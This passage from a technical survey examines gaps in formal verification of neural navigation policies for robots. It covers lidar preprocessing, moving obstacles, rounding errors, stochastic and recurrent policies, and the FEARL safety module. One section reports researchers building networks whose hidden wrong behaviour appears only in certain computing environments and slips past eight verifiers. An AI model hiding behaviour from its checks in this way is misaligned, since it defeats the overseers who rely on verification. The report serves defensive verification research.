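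Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2020) keep more detail in *Learn to Navigate Maplessly with Varied LiDAR Configurations*. Their model extracts features from every point the lidar detects and bases its decision on a few of them. They report promising results among small obstacles with a high-resolution lidar. But such a network takes the full scan as input, so a property would need an interval for every beam.

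How the robot's software prepares the readings matters as much as the number of beams. Corsi, Kim and Fox reduced 1,080 readings to 11 rays for their physical robot. The rays are 18° apart, so most of the forward scan never reaches the network. For each ray, they averaged about five neighbouring beams instead of taking the minimum, which can hide an obstacle. If two of the five beams hit a post at 0.3 metres and the other three hit a wall at 2 metres, the ray reads 1.32 metres.

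If a ray has no valid reading, the software enters the maximum, 3 metres, so a sensor fault is recorded as open space. This is sensible in a large hall, where there may be nothing in range. But this robot drove in an indoor area of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres with a lidar that reaches 12 metres, so treating a missing reading as an obstacle would have been safer.

A verifier can take such faults into account only if someone models them. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* uses two fault models for the racing car in the hallway. One drops five randomly chosen beams for a whole run, which the paper calls crude because real reflections come and go. The other is a generative network, trained on real scans, that produces plausible readings for a given position of the car. The learned model is more realistic, but it describes only one building. Ivanov and colleagues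 could reproduce the missing beams in simulation but still could not train a policy that was robust to them.

### One scan contains no speed

Amir and colleagues left moving obstacles to future work. Their upper limit of 0.185 metres for the front beam is sufficient only for stationary ones.

Suppose each 5 cm step takes a quarter of a second and a cylinder approaches the robot at 0.2 metres per second. The property does not apply at a reading of 0.22 metres. If the robot steps forward, the cylinder also moves 5 cm, so the distance falls to 0.12 metres and the two collide. If the cylinder were moving away at the same speed, the distance would stay at 0.22 metres and the step would be safe. A policy that receives a single scan has to choose the same action in both cases. *Beyond Visibility Limits* adds the robot's velocities to the input, but these do not show how fast the obstacle is moving.

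One conservative option is to assume the obstacle's worst-case speed, which raises the upper limit of the interval to 0.185 metres plus the distance the obstacle can cover in one step. The limit is then 0.235 metres for the cylinder and 0.435 metres for a person walking at 1 metre per second. Under the wider property, the robot also may not move close to a stationary wall, so it would have trouble in corridors and doorways. Even then, an UNSAT result proves only that the robot does not step towards the obstacle. The obstacle can still run into the robot while it turns on the spot.

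The policy could instead receive the last two scans and estimate speed from them. This doubles the number of lidar inputs, and a plain box on these inputs would allow an obstacle to jump across the room between scans. A linear constraint can limit how much each reading changes, but a strict limit would exclude some real situations because a thin obstacle can enter or leave a beam suddenly.

### Rounding in the program that runs

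Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a robot's computer rounds. The usual single-precision format stores 24 significant binary digits, so above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only even whole numbers. This affects a simple sum:

- 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because adding 1 first yields 16,777,217, which rounds back to 16,777,216.
- 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1, as it should.
- In double precision, which stores 53 digits, both orders give 1.

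Rounding can also change the robot's action when the numbers are smaller. Suppose the exact score is 1.00000001 for turning left and 1 for going forward. The robot should turn, and an exact verifier would return UNSAT. In single precision both scores round to 1, so a program that lists forward first and breaks ties by taking the first action would drive forward.

Floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's answer. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents images that a neural-network classifier misclassified when it ran, although a complete verifier had reported that no such images existed. The errors also differed between implementations of the same network, so a counterexample for one implementation was not necessarily a counterexample for another.

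Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can account for its own rounding errors, as several now do, and still fail to guarantee how the deployed network behaves. Such a verifier correctly bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic, but the program on the robot produces slightly different results, which depend on its numerical precision and the order in which it adds numbers. Parallel hardware may change that order from run to run.

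To show that the difference can matter, Szász and colleagues built image classifiers that behave normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. One network was 98% accurate at one precision and 0.1% accurate at the other. They tested eight verifiers, including the method behind the "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN, and every one missed some of the hidden behaviour.

These networks were built deliberately, so they are not evidence that ordinary policies often fail this way. The risk is greatest if an operator downloads a policy from someone else. For a policy trained in-house, a standard bound from numerical analysis suggests that rounding errors are small. In single precision, the error from adding n products is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, regardless of the order in which they are added. A neuron in the second layer of the Turtlebot's network adds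 16 products and a constant, so its own error is at most about a millionth of that sum. Later layers can amplify the error, but an engineer can bound the amplification too.

Several conservative remedies follow:

- Require a turn to beat forward by more than the largest possible rounding error, instead of by any amount. A network with enormous weights that cancel each other would have a large error bound and fail this check.
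- Fix the precision, the rounding rule and the order of operations on the robot, and make the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation is then sound for the running program.
- Use fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, or a quantized network, which avoids floating-point numbers altogether.

Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that is sound in every computing environment, and they expect any practical solution to need strong assumptions about the computer. A small navigation policy can meet such assumptions relatively easily. It has only a few hundred weights, so a single processor core can do the calculations in a fixed order and still keep up with the robot.

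A scaling mistake would do far more damage than rounding. If the verified network expects distances divided by 3.5 metres and the robot's software divides them by 1 metre, the network receives 0.175 instead of 0.05 for an obstacle at 17.5 cm. That value is outside the input range the property covers, so the proof does not apply. Corsi, Kim and Fox state that their verified network remains valid on the physical robot only if the readings keep the bounds and scaling used in verification.

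### Policies that choose at random

The running policy can also select actions differently from the verified one. Amir and colleagues would verify a stochastic policy as a deterministic one that always takes the most probable action. Suppose the robot faces an obstacle and its policy assigns 40% to left and 30% each to forward and right. The policy passes the check because left is the most probable action, but if the robot samples its actions, it drives into the obstacle 30% of the time.

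Continuous actions have the same problem. *Beyond Visibility Limits* trains a policy that samples actions from a normal distribution and squashes them into the range −1 to 1. If the average speed before squashing is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the robot still moves forward in 31% of its decisions, even though a check of the average would pass.

The simplest solution is to switch off the randomness after training, so that the robot runs the policy the verifier checked. If the randomness must stay on, the property can instead limit the probability of an unsafe action. Policies for discrete actions usually convert scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. If at least one turn outscores forward by 4.6, the probability of forward is at most 1%. This condition is linear in the scores, so an ordinary verifier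 can check it. As with a probabilistic shield, the risk still accumulates. At 1% per decision, the chance of at least one unsafe action reaches 63% after 100 decisions.

### Larger networks and camera images

Most verified navigation policies have 16 to 64 neurons per layer. The robots that now follow spoken or written instructions use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into movements. One version of the robot by Corsi, Kim and Fox uses SmolVLA, a small model of this kind whose backbone has about 256 million parameters, roughly 530,000 times as many as the 483 in the Turtlebot policy. According to Manganaris and colleagues, the complexity that makes these robots useful also limits how much confidence anyone can have in them.

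Verifiers already handle some networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters, so size is only part of the problem. Marzari and colleagues point out that transformers, the architecture of most such models, violate the assumption that a network is linear once each neuron is fixed as active or inactive. Transformers also process histories of varying length, while a property describes a fixed list of inputs.

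Safety properties are hard to write for camera images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and no set of intervals on those numbers corresponds to "an obstacle is close ahead". An engineer can take one recorded image, bound each pixel value within a small interval, and prove that slight changes in brightness do not alter the network's decision. The proof does not cover the same obstacle seen from another angle or in another colour.

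Image networks usually contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. Ivanov and colleagues avoided these layers even for lidar, because their tools would have had to unroll each one into a much larger fully connected layer. They noted in 2019 that some tools could verify convolutional networks alone, but that verifying them together with a vehicle's motion was still an open problem.

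### Policies with memory

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous hidden state and the new observation. This lets a policy retain information about an obstacle that has left the robot's field of view, or estimate speed from successive scans. But the same observation can lead to different actions, depending on earlier observations.

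Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published a method for such policies in May 2026. They fix the situation and its observation, then ask for what share of the possible hidden states the policy chooses a forbidden action. A box of hidden states contains many that no history could produce, just as a box of lidar readings contains impossible scans. Their method, RNN-ProVe, filters these out in three steps:

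1. During training, it records the hidden states that occur in each situation.
2. It trains a classifier to predict whether a hidden state could occur in a given situation.
3. It draws random hidden states, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and counts how many of them lead to a forbidden action.

The tests used agents that move around small grids with obstacles. The table compares RNN-ProVe, using a million samples, with a much slower verifier based on linear bounds and with random sampling that keeps impossible hidden states:

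| Grid | Numbers in the hidden state | Linear bounds | Sampling without the filter | RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 seconds | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.0 points |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 seconds | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 points |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | no answer in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 points |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds in each case. Without the filter, the violation rate on the smallest grid appears about 17 times as high. Marzari and Marchesini also applied the method to pairs of agents that push a box together, with hidden states of up to 32 numbers.

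Each stated margin is the sum of the classifier's measured error, the uncertainty in that measurement and the sampling error, and holds with 99% confidence. If the measured error is 1%, a total margin of 5 points at 99.9% confidence leaves 2 points for each of the other two terms, and each of them then requires about 10,400 samples.

The margin may be too narrow, however, because the theorem expresses the error as a share of all hidden states, while the method reports violations as a share of the accepted ones. On the largest grid, the classifier had an error rate of 1.64% and accepted 12.7% of the samples. If that error rate applies to random hidden states, up to about 13% of the accepted states could be impossible. Even with the stated margin, the result for that grid is compatible with no violations.

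The classifier may also classify a hidden state as impossible because it never occurred in training, although the robot could reach it in a new building. RNN-ProVe works with discrete situations and observations, so it would have to be extended to handle a lidar policy. Marzari and Marchesini suggest dividing continuous readings into discrete values but leave this to future work.

### A small verified network after a large model

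In June 2026, Corsi, Kim and Fox presented FEARL, which combines a large model with a small, verifiable network. The large model compresses the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, called the context. The small network, called the safety module, receives the context and readings from safety sensors such as the lidar.

Verification covers only the safety module, which has two layers of 32 neurons. In the version with SmolVLA, the module takes 11 lidar readings and 16 context numbers as input and has about 2,050 parameters. A fixed function keeps every context number between −1 and 1, so the precondition can include all possible contexts. A property that holds for every context still holds if the large model misidentifies something in the image or reports an object that isn't there. The analysis of this version took about 45 minutes.

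The guarantee is probabilistic, because ε-ProVe certifies boxes by sampling. In simulation, the target was at most 0.5% of violations in the certified volume, with 99.99% confidence. Corsi, Kim and Fox turn this into a limit on how often the shielded robot breaks a property:

violation rate per step ≤ ρ · d · μ

Here ρ is 0.005, d is the same relative density as in the limit on the lost return, and μ is now the certified share of the input space. For the indoor task with a custom controller, μ is 0.789, so the limit exceeds 100% once d is above about 250. That module has 23 inputs, and if each stayed within half of its range, d would be at least 2²³, or more than 8 million. This limit is therefore as loose as the one on the lost return, and the evidence for safety comes mainly from the test runs.

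For the physical robot, the team reduced the number of random points from 3,500 to 100 to save time, and reported the same 0.5% target with 97.6% confidence. These figures seem inconsistent. If 0.5% of the points in a box were violations, a test of 100 random points would still find none about 61% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence that the box meets the target.

The properties also leave gaps. One forbids going forward if the three middle rays all read 0.2 metres or less. These rays span 36°, so an obstacle 19 cm ahead has to be about 12 cm wide to shorten all three. A table leg 4 cm wide shortens only the middle ray, so no property applies. A box that contains this situation can then be certified even if the policy drives into the leg. A separate property for each ray would close this gap, but would still miss obstacles that fit between the rays.

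FEARL can also protect only against dangers that its safety sensors measure. Corsi, Kim and Fox give the example of a glass too close to the edge of a table, a danger that a robot has to recognise from an image. The proof does not cover whether the large model chose the right destination. In one physical trial, a faulty tracker misreported the robot's position. The robot still avoided obstacles, because the safety module uses lidar for that, but its estimate of the task was wrong.
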